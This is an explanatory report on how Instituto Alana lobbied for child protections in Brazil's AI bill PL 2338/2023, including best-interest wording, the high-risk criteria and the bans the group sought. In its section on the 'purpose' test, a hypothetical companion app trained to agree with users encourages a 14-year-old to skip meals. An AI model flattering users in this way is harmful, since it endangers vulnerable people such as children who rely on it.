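# Instituto Alana and child protection in Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023

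## What is Instituto Alana, and what would the bill do?

Instituto Alana is a Brazilian non-profit organisation that works for the rights of children (under 12 in Brazilian law) and adolescents (12 to 17). It says it began in 1994 in Jardim Pantanal, a neighbourhood in the east of São Paulo. Since 2022 it has pressed Congress to include protections for children and adolescents in a general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The proposed law, PL 2338/2023, would sort AI systems by how much harm they could do, ban the most dangerous and attach duties to other dangerous systems. Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the bill in May 2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and later sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house.

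### From toy adverts to personal data

Alana's work on AI grew out of its work on advertising. In 2006 it started Criança e Consumo ("Child and Consumption"), a programme that aims to end all marketing to children up to the age of 12. Its staff look for offending adverts, write to the company and take cases to consumer agencies or prosecutors, which can take years. Instituto Alana's *Relatório de atividades 2013* (2023) records that a 2009 complaint about the channel Baby TV ended four years later in a settlement between São Paulo's prosecutors and Fox.

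Alana also has a seat on Conanda, the national council for the rights of children and adolescents, and counts the council's Resolution 163 of 2014 among its victories. According to Instituto Alana's *Relatório de Atividades 2024* (2026), the resolution made advertising to children illegal in Brazil. Instituto Alana's *Relatório 2021* (2023) describes a study that found such adverts still running on pay television in 2020.

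When adverts moved to phones, the programme began to address digital advertising. Such advertising relies on personal data, so an organisation that wants to keep advertisers away from children also has to deal with data collection, profiling and the algorithms that decide what a child sees. In 2021 Alana celebrated a court ruling that barred ViaQuatro, the operator of a São Paulo metro line, from capturing data with cameras. In 2023 it made digital rights one of its three areas of work. In 2024 it reported that child influencers were promoting online casinos on Instagram, and São Paulo's prosecutors opened an investigation.

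Most of Instituto Alana's money comes from one family. In June 2013 Ana Lúcia Villela and Alfredo Egydio Villela Filho, its president and vice-president, gave it an endowment of R$300 million, whose income was meant to sustain it for 50 years. According to the 2021 report, that income still maintained the institute. Instituto Alana also describes two sister organizations: Alana Lab, a business arm that invests in companies and works in entertainment, and the Alana Foundation, a family philanthropy. Individual projects also have outside partners, including the British embassy. On its *Transparency* page, the institute promises independently audited yearly accounts and lists both donors among its leaders. Alana can therefore lobby on technology law without grants from technology companies, but its main funders also run it.

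### Three legal ideas

Alana bases its case on AI on existing Brazilian law. It made this case in May 2024 in *Inteligência Artificial para a prioridade absoluta dos direitos e do melhor interesse* (2024), an article-by-article commentary on a draft of the bill. Alana relies mostly on three ideas there and in its other writing, and they are easy to confuse.

Absolute priority comes from Article 227 of the 1988 Constitution, which obliges family, society and state to secure rights for the young "with absolute priority", including life, health, education, leisure and dignity, and to keep them safe from neglect, discrimination, exploitation and violence. When claims compete, those of children and adolescents go first. Alana has run a project on the article since November 2013. In a Datafolha poll of 2,060 people that Alana commissioned that year, 94% were in favour of governments following the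 rule, but 81% said they were at best "more or less" informed about children's rights.

Full protection (*proteção integral*) is the organising principle of the ECA, Brazil's 1990 Statute of the Child and Adolescent. It means that family, society and the state share a duty to protect all the rights of children and adolescents. Article 227 of the Constitution already assigns this duty to the same three. Technology companies are part of society, so they cannot leave the whole job to parents.

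The best interest of the child comes from Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Brazil brought into its own law by decree in 1990. Anyone who takes an action concerning a child must treat that child's best interest as a primary consideration. This is weaker than "absolute priority", because other considerations can outweigh it, but it is easier to apply, because an official making a particular choice knows what to ask. Alana holds that the Convention has constitutional rank in Brazil, and wanted the best interest of the child written into the bill itself.

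Suppose a city buys software that ranks applicants for places at its secondary schools. If the software turns out to disadvantage some pupils, absolute priority means the city must put the pupils ahead of its budget, even when the repair is expensive. Full protection means that the city must protect pupils' schooling and equal treatment as well as their data privacy, and that the vendor shares the responsibility. Best interest applies to the earlier decision about whether ranking pupils this way is good for them at all.

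Article 3 of the Convention names welfare institutions, courts, administrative authorities and legislatures, but not software companies. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which oversees the treaty, dealt with companies directly in its General Comment No. 25 on the digital environment. According to Alana's summary, the Committee wants the child's best interest to be a primary consideration in regulating, developing and managing digital technology. Companies should assess the effect on children's rights whenever they put a new technology on the market. Digital tools may support education and health care, but they should not replace in-person access or widen inequalities in provision.

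General comments guide states in applying the treaty but are not part of it. Alana, which cites General Comment 25 to Congress as an international standard, is not a neutral interpreter of it. By its own account, Alana took an active part in drafting the comment, and it hosted an online regional launch in 2021.

### How the bill sorts AI systems

The bill's mechanisms are easiest to see in the version Pacheco (2023) filed, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*. The Senate later changed parts of it but kept the basic structure.

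As a first step, Article 13 of the 2023 bill required the supplier of any AI system to make a preliminary assessment of its risk class before release. The vendor of the school software, for example, would check the product's purpose against the bill's lists. Even a supplier that concluded its system was not high-risk had to keep a record, so that a regulator could later hold it to account.

The next step is to determine the system's risk class. The highest class is "excessive risk", and systems in it are prohibited. The 2023 bill put three kinds of system there: those that use subliminal techniques to push people into harmful behaviour, those that exploit a group's vulnerabilities (such as age) to the same end, and certain government scoring schemes. The school software would normally not belong to any of these categories. But if the city fed it a universal score of each family's social behaviour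 and allocated places accordingly, it could well fall under the ban on scoring.

The software falls into the next category down, "high risk". Article 17 listed 14 high-risk purposes, and one was education, including systems that determine access to schools or that evaluate and monitor students. Because the classification is based on purpose, even a fair ranking tool is high-risk if a child's schooling depends on it.

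A high-risk system may operate subject to certain duties. The main one is an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents the system's effects on fundamental rights and the steps taken to reduce harm. The 2023 bill also gave rights to anyone affected by an AI system, whatever the system's risk class. A rejected applicant, for example, could ask for a free explanation, due within 15 days (extendable once). If the decision affected her significantly, she could contest it and ask for human review. Makers of systems intended for children or adolescents had to design them so that these users could understand how the systems worked and what their own rights were.

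The bill would leave everything else largely unregulated. A chatbot that tells parents when term starts would have to follow little beyond the general rules on data protection and fundamental rights. The news outlet Brasil de Fato reports that the text passed by the Senate does not list low-risk uses, and suggests virtual assistants and translation tools as likely examples. It also reports that entrance examinations and education are still among the high-risk areas, so the school software would face an impact assessment under the Senate text too.

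The first step, the preliminary assessment, did change. *Classificação de Riscos* (2025), by Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups, argued that the assessment should be compulsory, which implies that the Senate text leaves it optional. The coalition responded to concerns about innovation by arguing that the bill already exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so a mandatory assessment would not affect them. That seems right, but an assessment would still place some burden on a small company when it sells its product, and the coalition itself allows for lighter requirements in that case. The school software would be on the high-risk list either way, but a vendor that skipped the assessment would have no record of the software's risk level, and the city might buy it without knowing it was high-risk.

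The Senate text also makes the SIA responsible for keeping the lists up to date. The SIA is a national system of regulators supervised by the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. Data Privacy Brasil's *Nota técnica Sistema nacional de governança e regulação de IA* (2025) identifies its two central actors as a competent authority and the sector regulators, with open legal questions about how their powers are divided. Business wanted more influence in the SIA, and a supplementary vote by the Senate rapporteur, in the records of the Senado Federal, describes an amendment that would have added three representatives of employers' confederations. The committee did not accept it.

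The power to update the high-risk list matters a lot to a group like Alana because it allows uses to be added after the law passes. The 2023 bill set out nine criteria for adding a use, any one of which was enough. One was that the system affects a specific vulnerable group. Before updating the list, the authority had to consult the sector regulator and the public, and analyse the regulatory impact. The bill also let the authority reclassify a single product. If the school's vendor had called its software low-risk, the authority could overrule the vendor, demand an impact assessment and penalise a false or incomplete self-assessment.

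### From the jurists' commission to the Chamber

Alana was involved in the Senate's work on AI regulation before PL 2338 existed. In 2022 the Senate was considering three older AI bills and asked a commission of jurists to draft a replacement. The commission invited Pedro Hartung, a lawyer who is now Alana's director of children's policies and rights, to a panel on 29 April that covered child protection, public security, industry and banking.

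According to the transcript in Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), Hartung, a campaigner against toy adverts, said that the subject was every AI system that affects children, directly or indirectly, and not only products made for them. He granted that AI could help, for instance with assistive technology for children with disabilities, but complained that companies mostly used it for commercial exploitation. He described Hello Barbie, a talking doll that Alana had bought and tested, whose conversation kept returning to fashion. He also recalled the British pupils who had protested in the streets against an algorithm that set the grades they needed for university, which is similar to the school admissions case.

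He asked the commission to put children at the centre of its work and to require developers to build children's rights into their systems from the design stage. He said that consent was not enough, and that governments and companies needed to be educated about children's rights before parents were. He then took up the European Union's category of "unacceptable risk" and proposed that it cover any AI practice that violates the rights of children and adolescents.

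A ban on systems that violate rights is hard to oppose in principle, but developers need to know in advance which systems are prohibited, and a violation may only become apparent after release. Pacheco's bill, which grew out of the commission's work, was much narrower. It banned systems that exploit age to induce harmful behaviour, and its ten founding principles did not mention children.

The dates below come from Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the official record of the bill's progress. Pacheco filed the bill on 3 May 2023. On 16 August the Senate's presidency joined it to the other AI bills and sent them all to a temporary committee on AI. A week later Senator Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur, the member who writes the committee's report and proposes its text. The committee held ten public hearings that autumn and four more in 2024. The record lists the speakers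 at all fourteen, and nobody from Alana is among them. Speakers at the hearing on risk classes, on 1 July 2024, came mainly from business, including the software companies' association and the national confederation of industry.

In late April 2024 Gomes's office released a preliminary replacement text, and Alana commented on it in detail, in writing, the following month. Alana dates the release to 25 April. ITS Rio, a technology policy institute in Rio de Janeiro, dates it to 24 April in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) and complains of the short time for comment. The draft's founding principles now included children and adolescents, "with absolute priority".

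Gomes presented a formal report on 7 June and revised it repeatedly as senators filed nearly 200 amendments. The committee approved his text on 5 December, and the full Senate passed it five days later. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara* describes the Senate vote as symbolic, meaning there was no roll call and so no tally of who was in favour. The official record names four senators who were against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The text went to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, because the constitution requires one house to review what the other has passed.

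## What became of Alana's proposals on the best interest of the child?

Alana got much of the wording it asked for. On 7 June 2024, within weeks of Alana's commentary, the Senate rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, presented a report that used several of Alana's phrases almost word for word. But his text dropped "absolute priority" for children and adolescents, and it applied the "best interest" standard to elderly and disabled people too, which Alana had opposed.

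Most of this history concerns two clauses. One is an item in Article 2, which lists the law's founding principles. The other, renumbered between drafts, is a rule on AI systems aimed at vulnerable groups. Instituto Alana's *Prioridade Absoluta*, a set of slides for a Chamber hearing in July 2025, quotes the Senate's wording of both.

| Stage | Founding principle (Article 2) | Rule on systems "aimed at" (*que se destinem a*) vulnerable groups |
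|---|---|---|
| 2023 bill | Nothing on vulnerable groups | Article 7 §3: users must be able to understand the system and their rights |
| April 2024 draft | "Absolute priority" (*absoluta prioridade*) for children and adolescents | Article 8 §2: simple, clear language; best interest of all vulnerable groups |
| Alana, May 2024 | Absolute priority for their "rights and best interest" (*direitos e melhor interesse*) | Duties over the whole life cycle; language suited to age and cognitive capacity; best interest for children and adolescents only |
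| Senate text, December 2024 | "Full protection" (*proteção integral*) and best interest; no absolute priority | Article 5 §2: whole life cycle; language suited to age and cognitive capacity; best interest "of these groups" (*desses grupos*) |

### Losing "absolute priority"

The April draft added item XIV, on vulnerable groups, to Article 2. It singled out elderly and disabled people and, "with absolute priority", children and adolescents. In May, Instituto Alana asked to keep that phrase and to specify that the priority applied to children's and adolescents' rights and best interest. It also wanted the item to cover promoting the rights of vulnerable groups, because AI can widen opportunities as well as do harm.

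Gomes accepted the promotion of rights and the reference to best interest. But his June text, in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), replaced absolute priority with "full protection".

Of Alana's three legal ideas, only absolute priority puts children and adolescents first when claims compete, so this exchange of one constitutional principle for another may be less fair than it looks.

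Suppose a regulator is writing rules for homework apps. A strict rule would protect pupils better, but small Brazilian firms might not be able to afford it. Article 2 also lists innovation and free enterprise, and the June text added Brazil's competitiveness in international markets. If the list had included absolute priority, the regulator would have had to start from the pupils' interest. Under the Senate text, it can weigh that interest against the others on the list and might reasonably choose a milder rule.

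The loss is limited, though. Article 227 of the Constitution gives children absolute priority whatever the AI law says, so prosecutors could challenge the milder rule in court. Founding principles also mainly guide how judges and regulators read the rest of a law, and they carry no fines of their own. But someone now has to make the argument for absolute priority, and has to base it on sources outside the AI law.

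In 2025, Alana asked the Chamber to restore the phrase. In its slides, it calls this a return to the April draft, which is not quite right because the proposed wording keeps the reference to promoting rights that was added in June. The proposal also leaves out full protection and best interest, so Alana was willing to drop words from this item that it had asked for a year earlier. Their omission here mattered less because both ideas appear elsewhere in the bill.

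Choosing between full protection and the absolute precedence of children's and adolescents' interests may not have been necessary. Congress was then also working on ECA Digital, the 2025 law on protecting children and adolescents online. An August version of that bill, *PL 2628 2022* (2025), listed both principles among its foundations.

### Who changed the words?

The changes of June 2024 must have come through Gomes's office, which had been collecting comments from outside groups, since no senator's amendment explains them. The Senado Federal's official record shows only six amendments to the bill by then. Senators had filed all six before the April draft came out, and none dealt with children, according to Gomes's summary.

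Much of it very probably came from Alana. Alana had asked for eight changes to Article 2 alone. Gomes made five in full, including one that put consumer protection ahead of free enterprise and one that added the reduction of inequality to the aims of research. He made two in part, one to item XIV and one to an item on education about AI, where he left out Alana's word "critical". He did not add the last, a new principle of solidarity between generations.

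Two smaller requests about children also succeeded. One concerned the definition of vulnerability, which in the April draft gave children, elderly people and disabled people as its examples. Instituto Alana objected that this left out adolescents, who are at a distinct stage of development and have their own needs, and the June definition names them. Alana did not repeat the point in its 2025 slides, which suggests that the wording lasted.

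Alana's other request was for a separate principle of full protection in Article 3, and the June text includes it in Alana's exact words. The principle also seems to have survived, since the 2025 slides include a request that deputies preserve a commitment to full protection. The slides cite it as "Article 2, XVII", which is probably a slip for Article 3. Two items in Article 3 of the June text are numbered VI, and full protection becomes item XVII once the numbering is corrected. Elsewhere, the slides correctly place the founding principle on vulnerable groups at item XIV of Article 2.

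Gomes thanked Alana by name in his report, along with about 30 other organisations, including the banks' federation, a consumer institute and technology industry associations. Some of these may have sent similar suggestions, and one may have objected to "absolute priority", but Gomes gave no reason for removing the phrase. In his next report, in Senado Federal's *Pauta da 18ª Reunião* (2024), he explains that the Senate analyses the outside contributions it receives but, unlike the organisers of a public consultation, does not publish them. Lobbying on the bill is therefore easiest to trace where a group published its own note, as Alana did.

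Neither clause changed in substance after June, despite the many amendments submitted. In his *Complementação de Voto* of 28 November, Gomes partly accepted Senator Alessandro Vieira's Amendment 133, on the list of prohibited systems, to widen the protection of children and adolescents.

### Whom does "best interest" cover?

The bill that the Senado Federal published in 2023 required only that vulnerable groups be able to understand the systems aimed at them. The April draft instead required transparency, simple language and consideration of the groups' best interest.

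Alana asked for transparency and clear language at every stage of a system's life cycle, from first design to monitoring after release, and for language suited to the user's age and cognitive capacity. Gomes adopted both proposals. For instance, the maker of a reading tutor for eight-year-olds could not launch it with instructions written for adults and simplify them later. Alana also tried to bring back the 2023 test but failed. The Senate text requires clear language, but it does not require that the child be able to understand how the tutor works and use her rights against the company.

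Gomes also cut a reference to development. The April draft required companies to consider best interest when they "developed and implemented" a system, but the Senate text mentions only implementation. The tutor's developer might argue that this part of the duty falls on the school that uses the tutor. However, the Senate text refers to the whole life cycle earlier in the same sentence, which suggests that the duty also applies to the developer, so a regulator would have to decide.

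The main disagreement was over who "best interest" applies to. Instituto Alana argued that the term has a settled meaning in Brazilian and international law, specific to children and adolescents, and that Congress should not extend it to other groups. It cited General Comment 14, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child's guidance on the subject, and described best interest as a constitutional principle, a substantive right and a rule of procedure.

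In the earlier example of the eight-year-old and her reading tutor, best interest as a principle means that if a legal rule can be read in two ways, the reading that serves her better should prevail. As a right, it entitles her to have her interest assessed and given weight. As a rule of procedure, it requires whoever makes the decision to examine the likely effect on her beforehand.

Alana's wording would have given absolute priority to the rights and best interest of children and adolescents, and would also have required "maximum consideration and respect" for the fundamental rights of elderly and disabled people.

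A stronger argument for this split than Alana's is that best interest suits people for whom others often have to decide. An eight-year-old cannot judge what an AI tutor does with her data, but most elderly and disabled adults can. A company that must act in these adults' best interest may take this as permission to decide for them. For example, a bank's app might block a pensioner's transfers for his own good even though he understands what he is doing. The UN convention on disability rights, which also binds Brazil, lists the freedom to make one's own choices among its principles.

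The case for one standard is mostly practical. Some systems serve several groups, a disabled child belongs to two of them, and a company is less likely to apply the wrong test if there is only one. On its face, extending the standard to other groups also takes nothing from children, since a judge can still give the term its full meaning under the Convention when the user is a child.

Children could lose out where they compete with the other groups. Suppose a city uses software to allocate seats on adapted minibuses to disabled schoolchildren and elderly patients. Under the Senate text, the city would have to consider the best interest of both, without ranking them. Alana's version would have put the children first. That is not clearly right, because Brazil's statute on older people also promises them absolute priority. Alana seems to have been right about adults, but the broader wording probably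 does children little harm.

Gomes broadened another of Alana's requests in the same way. Alana wanted meaningful human supervision wherever a high-risk system could endanger the full development, health or psychological integrity of children and adolescents. The June text lists the same harms but applies them "especially" to vulnerable groups in general.

In 2025 Instituto Alana proposed a simpler wording for Article 5 §2, which would require companies to consider the rights of all vulnerable groups and the best interest of children and adolescents. This is better than its 2024 version because it addresses the problem of deciding for adults without ranking one group above another.

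### "Aimed at" or "affecting"?

In its 2025 proposal, Alana also asked for the rule to cover systems that affect (*que impactem*) vulnerable groups. Every earlier version, including Alana's own of May 2024, covered systems aimed at those groups. This change of verb may matter more than anything else in the clause.

A company might sell a general chatbot to adults for office work, while many 15-year-olds also use it for homework and for advice about their friends and their health. If the company did not design the chatbot for teenagers or advertise it to them, it could argue under the Senate text that Article 5 §2 does not apply, however many teenagers use the product. If the rule covered systems that affect vulnerable groups, the company would have to consider teenagers' best interest and use language they can follow.

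The company might answer that it cannot tell how old its users are. Gomes gave that argument some support in November 2024, when he made the implementation of the bill's rights depend on what is technically feasible, though with a duty to look for effective alternatives. One alternative might be a version of the chatbot that is safe for teenagers by default.

Alana's wording would also cover systems that children never use. City officials use the school admissions software, so its vendor could say it is aimed at them, even though it clearly affects pupils. Pedro Hartung had asked the jurists' commission for equally broad coverage in 2022.

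The problem with Alana's wording is that almost everything affects some child or elderly person. If a bank refuses a father a loan because of his credit score, the decision also affects his daughter. The June text defined an affected person as anyone on whom a system has a direct or indirect impact, and a court might well read Alana's verb, "affect", just as broadly. The bank would then have to consider the best interest of a child it does not know about, and it is unclear what age-appropriate language would mean for a system that never communicates with her.

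The August 2025 text of the ECA Digital bill, *PL 2628 2022*, had a narrower test. It covered products and services that were aimed at children and adolescents or that they might use. That test would include the chatbot and exclude the credit score, but it would also exclude the school admissions software.

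## Which AI uses did Alana want restricted or banned, and which restrictions passed the Senate?

Alana's main success on high-risk systems was a criterion that lets regulators classify more products as high-risk if they could harm children. Its record on outright bans was mixed. The bill the Senate passed would ban autonomous weapons and AI tools made for producing sexual abuse material of minors, but it would let police use live facial recognition in several situations and would not ban advertising that targets children based on their profiles. A separate law, ECA Digital, has since banned that kind of advertising.

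### A criterion for harm to children

The April 2024 draft gave the SIA, the planned system of regulators, thirteen criteria for deciding which AI systems are high-risk. One covered systems that affect a vulnerable group, but none mentioned children. In May, Instituto Alana asked for a criterion covering systems that could harm "the development and the physical, psychological or moral integrity" of children and adolescents. Article 15, X of the Senate text matches Alana's wording except for one letter in a verb (*puder* became *poder*).

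The criterion entered the bill between May and December 2024. The match is so close that the criterion very probably came from Alana, although the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, also received comments from many other groups.

Article 15 sets the criteria the SIA uses when it details the high-risk list or adds to it, but does not itself put any system on the list. A system needs to meet only one criterion, though the SIA must also weigh how likely and how serious the harm would be.

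No item on the Senate's list covers companionship, so a company offering 14-year-olds a simulated friend to message could treat its app as ordinary software and skip the algorithmic impact assessment. If psychologists then reported that some teenagers had become dependent on the app and stopped seeing their friends, the SIA could rely on Article 15, X, because the app may be harming their development. It would first have to analyse the regulatory impact and let the public comment, including the companies affected. If it then listed companion apps for minors, the company would have to document the risks and what it had done to reduce them. The company could still petition the regulator, arguing for instance that its app admits only adults. This process would take time, during which the app would stay on the market without an impact assessment.

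The criterion on children is easy to meet because it requires only that a system *can* have a negative effect, and almost any product that teenagers use for hours can. The criterion on vulnerable groups became harder to meet. The April draft covered systems that affect such a group, while the Senate text covers only those that affect it "significantly". The threshold is therefore lower for children than for elderly or disabled people, which is closer to the priority Alana wanted than anything in the best-interest clauses.

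Alana had also asked for the high-risk list to include any system aimed at children and adolescents, accessible to them or affecting their rights. This would have made the companion app high-risk from the start, but also spelling checkers and search engines, since children can open them. The Senate did not adopt the proposal, and Alana did not repeat it in 2025. That was probably wise, because a regulator supervising thousands of harmless products would have less time for the companion app.

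### What is on the high-risk list?

In its slides for the July 2025 Chamber hearing, Instituto Alana asked deputies to keep two items already on the list, one on essential services and one on education.

Article 14, IV, on services, has the same wording as in the April draft. It covers AI that assesses who gets, keeps or loses essential services, including welfare benefits. Children rarely apply for benefits themselves, but they lose support if software wrongly cuts off their mother's payments.

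The item on education, Article 14, II, became narrower. The April draft covered AI that determines access to schools or that assesses and monitors students. The Senate text covers AI used in admissions only if it is a "determining factor" in the decision, and AI used in assessments only if the assessment is decisive for a student's progress. It exempts monitoring purely for security.

This could matter for a city that buys software to rank applicants to its secondary schools. The software is clearly a determining factor if officials simply follow its ranking, but if an official signs off each place, the vendor may argue that the ranking only advises her, even if she almost never departs from it. A school that puts face-recognition cameras at its gates for security alone would also fall outside this item, although the cameras would capture every pupil every day. Alana raised neither point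 in 2025, which is surprising because it had celebrated a court ruling against cameras in the São Paulo metro.

The biggest loss was the April draft's item on systems that recommend and distribute content on a large scale to maximise engagement and the time people spend, which describes the feeds of most social networks. Instituto Alana left the item unchanged in its May commentary, where it also warned that recommendation algorithms can promote commercial exploitation, but the Senate text omits the item. The rest of the list is unlikely to cover feeds, because a feed can keep a child awake at night without deciding anything about her schooling or her family's benefits. Regulators may not be able to restore the item, because the Senate text leaves rules on recommending online content to separate legislation if they could affect free expression.

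In 2025 Alana asked the Chamber to restore several deleted passages, but not this one, perhaps because it was counting on the ECA Digital bill, which dealt with online platforms directly.

### Why did industry object?

Business groups wanted fewer systems on the list and no open-ended power to add more. Several of them argued for this at a hearing on 4 September 2024, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Ata da 22ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024). Christina Aires, a lawyer for the CNI, the national confederation of industry, said that the bill did not make the risks clear and that developers had many doubts about it. She argued that if Congress used lists, they should be exhaustive. She said that owners of factory systems that connect machines to each other and use no personal data feared new duties for products that endanger nobody's rights.

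Courtney Lang of ITI, a technology industry council in Washington, said the criteria in Article 15 were too ambiguous for companies to tell whether their products were high-risk. She welcomed a clause in the draft at that time exempting systems that do not decide an outcome, and asked for further exemptions like those in the European Union's AI Act, such as one for narrow procedural tasks. Ronaldo Lemos of the technology policy institute ITS Rio complained that the government's AI plan promoted AI in health care while the bill treated much of it as high-risk.

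All five invited speakers criticised the bill, and Aires said she agreed with everything she had heard. Instituto Alana responded the following year that an open list lets regulation keep up with new technology, and that a company can contest its classification if it disagrees.

The example of companion apps supports Alana's position. With a closed list, Congress would have to pass a new law to add them, and the AI bill had already spent more than two years in Congress when Alana presented its slides.

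Lang still had a point, as Article 15, X shows. A start-up building a homework helper cannot know whether a regulator will later decide that it harms children's development. The duty to weigh probability and severity helps a little. It was not in the April draft and may come from Senator Marcos Pontes, who had requested the hearing. He had proposed scoring each risk from 1 to 5 for both probability and impact, in an amendment that Gomes accepted in part, according to Senado Federal. Lang also suggested official guidance like the EU's, which was being prepared with practical examples. That would probably help companies more, and Congress could provide for it without closing the list.

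Industry got the narrower education item and a guaranteed hearing for the affected sectors before the SIA changes the list, but not the closed list it wanted.

### Abuse material and the word "purpose"

Article 13 lists the prohibited systems. The April draft banned AI that makes it possible to produce or spread material showing child sexual abuse or exploitation (*abuso ou exploração sexual infantil*). Instituto Alana asked the Senate to name adolescents as well, because fake nudes of teenagers were already appearing in Brazilian schools. It cited a case in Rio de Janeiro in which police had identified some of the young people who made such images of girls at their school.

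The Senate named adolescents in the ban and extended it to the development of such systems. The April draft had covered only their implementation and use. But the Senate also put the ban under a new heading that limits it to AI "with the purpose of" enabling such material.

A tool whose maker advertises it for undressing photos of schoolgirls has that purpose, but a general image generator does not, even if pupils use it for the same thing. The generator would remain legal, though Article 13 requires its developer to take measures against prohibited uses. An undressing app with "adults only" in its terms of use is harder to classify, because a regulator would have to work out what the app is really for, perhaps from its adverts.

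In 2025 Instituto Alana asked the Chamber to remove the reference to purpose, so that the ban would again cover any system that makes it possible to produce abuse material. Taken literally, that goes too far, because it could ban nearly all ordinary image generators, since someone who defeats their safeguards may be able to produce such material.

Some critics doubted that the AI law should deal with such images. At the September hearing, a member of the public asked how Brazil would prevent sexual deepfakes like those then affecting women in South Korea. Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer on the panel, replied that Brazilian law already forbids using people's images in this way, whether or not the software uses AI (Senado Federal). He was right about the existing law, and Alana's slides cite two articles of the ECA that make it a crime to share or fake sexual images of minors. But those articles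 mainly target whoever makes or sends the picture, who in a school case is often another teenager. Banning the tool would put responsibility on the company that sells it, which is better placed to prevent further cases.

The word "purpose" is a bigger problem in the same article's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. In 2024 Alana asked for this ban to cover systems with the aim *or effect* of distorting behaviour, following a draft of the EU's AI Act. The Senate text includes "the objective or the effect", but under the heading that requires a purpose, so it is unclear how much "effect" still adds.

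Suppose the companion app encourages a lonely 14-year-old to skip meals because its developers trained it to agree with users. The company wanted subscriptions and did not intend to hurt her. Under the Senate text, the company could argue that the app was not meant to exploit her age. Under Alana's 2025 wording, the regulator would only have to show that the app exploited her vulnerability and that this led to the harm.

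The case for dropping "purpose" is therefore good here, but it is weaker for the general ban on inducing harmful behaviour, where Alana wanted the same change. A navigation app that sends drivers down a flooded road induces behaviour that harms them. Without a test of purpose, the law could ban the app, even though correcting the map would fix the problem.

### Advertising

Instituto Alana asked the Senate to prohibit AI that uses profiling, inferences or emotional analysis to direct commercial advertising at children and adolescents. Of the bans it requested, this was the closest to its original work. Alana relied on General Comment 25, under which states should outlaw such profiling for children of any age, and pointed out that the EU had already prohibited the practice in its Digital Services Act. The Senate did not adopt the ban, which is absent from Article 13 of its text, and Alana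 did not include the request in its 2025 slides.

Alana's wording would have prohibited an app from, for example, inferring from a girl's late-night messages that she is unhappy with her skin and then showing her an advert for face cream. It would not have prohibited the same advert beside a make-up video if the advertiser chose the video and knew nothing about the girl.

ECA Digital, which became law in September 2025, includes most of what Alana had wanted. It bans the use of profiling, emotional analysis, and virtual or augmented reality to target commercial advertising at children and adolescents. These rules have applied since 17 March 2026, so the face-cream advert is illegal whether or not the AI law mentions it. A second ban in the AI law would change little, except perhaps for companies that build advertising systems but do not run the apps that show the adverts.

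### Weapons and live facial recognition

The April draft banned autonomous weapons only if they did not allow meaningful human control, had unpredictable or indiscriminate effects, or broke international humanitarian law. Several paragraphs set conditions for using such weapons. Instituto Alana wanted a ban without exceptions and asked the Senate to delete those paragraphs. Its main argument was that, because the bill does not apply to national defence, any autonomous weapons it permitted would be for use at home, against Brazilians. Citing the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, Alana added that Brazil has more homicide victims aged up to 19 than any other country not at war.

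The Senate text bans autonomous weapons and drops the conditions the April draft had placed on the ban. Alana had asked for this, though others may well have too. The bill still does not cover the armed forces.

Alana did not get the restrictions it wanted on live facial recognition. The April draft banned real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, with four exceptions. Police could use it in a criminal investigation with a judge's authorisation, to look for victims and missing people, to respond to a crime in progress if the maximum sentence exceeded two years, and to catch fugitives or carry out arrest warrants. Alana supported the position of Coalizão Direitos na Rede and of *Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira* ("Take my face out of your sights"), a campaign against facial recognition in policing. Alana argued that the technology is especially inaccurate for people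 who are not white, that police already stop Black adolescents unjustly, and that constant surveillance in public places can harm children's freedom and development.

The Senate kept the ban and all four exceptions. The exception for missing people is the hardest for a children's organisation to oppose, because cameras that recognise faces might find an abducted child within minutes.

The exception for arrest warrants is much harder to defend, because it could leave the rule with little effect. The system has to scan every face in a crowd to find one wanted man. Someone in a large city always has an outstanding warrant, so the police would always have a reason to keep the cameras running. A Black 16-year-old might pass them every day on his way to school, risking a false match each time. The bill does require the use to be proportionate and an official to review the system's matches, which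 should prevent some wrongful stops. Congress could protect him better by keeping the exception for missing people and dropping the one for warrants.

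## What has Alana asked of the Chamber of Deputies?

Alana asked the Chamber to keep most of the Senate text, restore several duties that the Senate had cut or weakened, and add two protections for children. One would require developers of high-risk systems to consider whether children are likely to use them. The other would require companies to protect children in Brazil at least as well as children abroad. Deputies were still discussing the bill in October 2026, nearly fifteen months after Alana presented these proposals.

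### The hearing of July 2025

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), the committee planned hearings from June to September 2025, with different views on each panel, followed by a debate and vote on the rapporteur's report. Emanuella Ribeiro spoke for Alana on 8 July and said which parts of the Senate text should be kept and which should be changed.

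The list of provisions to keep mattered because deputies could also weaken the bill. Before the Senate vote, Brasil de Fato reported resistance to it from the national confederation of industry, Google and Meta.

Besides the open high-risk list and the criterion on harm to children, Instituto Alana wanted to keep several rules that would help families discover harm and get compensation for it. Developers would have to mark AI-generated content so that people could check where it came from. Regulators would put the conclusions of impact assessments, except for trade secrets, in an open database. Harm to consumers would stay under Brazil's consumer code, which generally makes suppliers liable without proof of fault. If a talking toy gave a six-year-old dangerous advice and she was hurt, her parents would have to show that the toy was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker had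 been careless.

Alana asked the Chamber to change the wording on best interest and the "purpose" test in the list of bans. Most of its other proposed changes would place duties on companies and public bodies.

### An optional first step

Alana wanted Article 12 to say that a company *must* (*deverá*) make a preliminary assessment of its system's risk class before release, as the April 2024 draft did. The Senate text says that it *may* (*poderá*). It is unclear who got this changed, though Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists the assessment among the subjects of the business-dominated hearing on risk classes.

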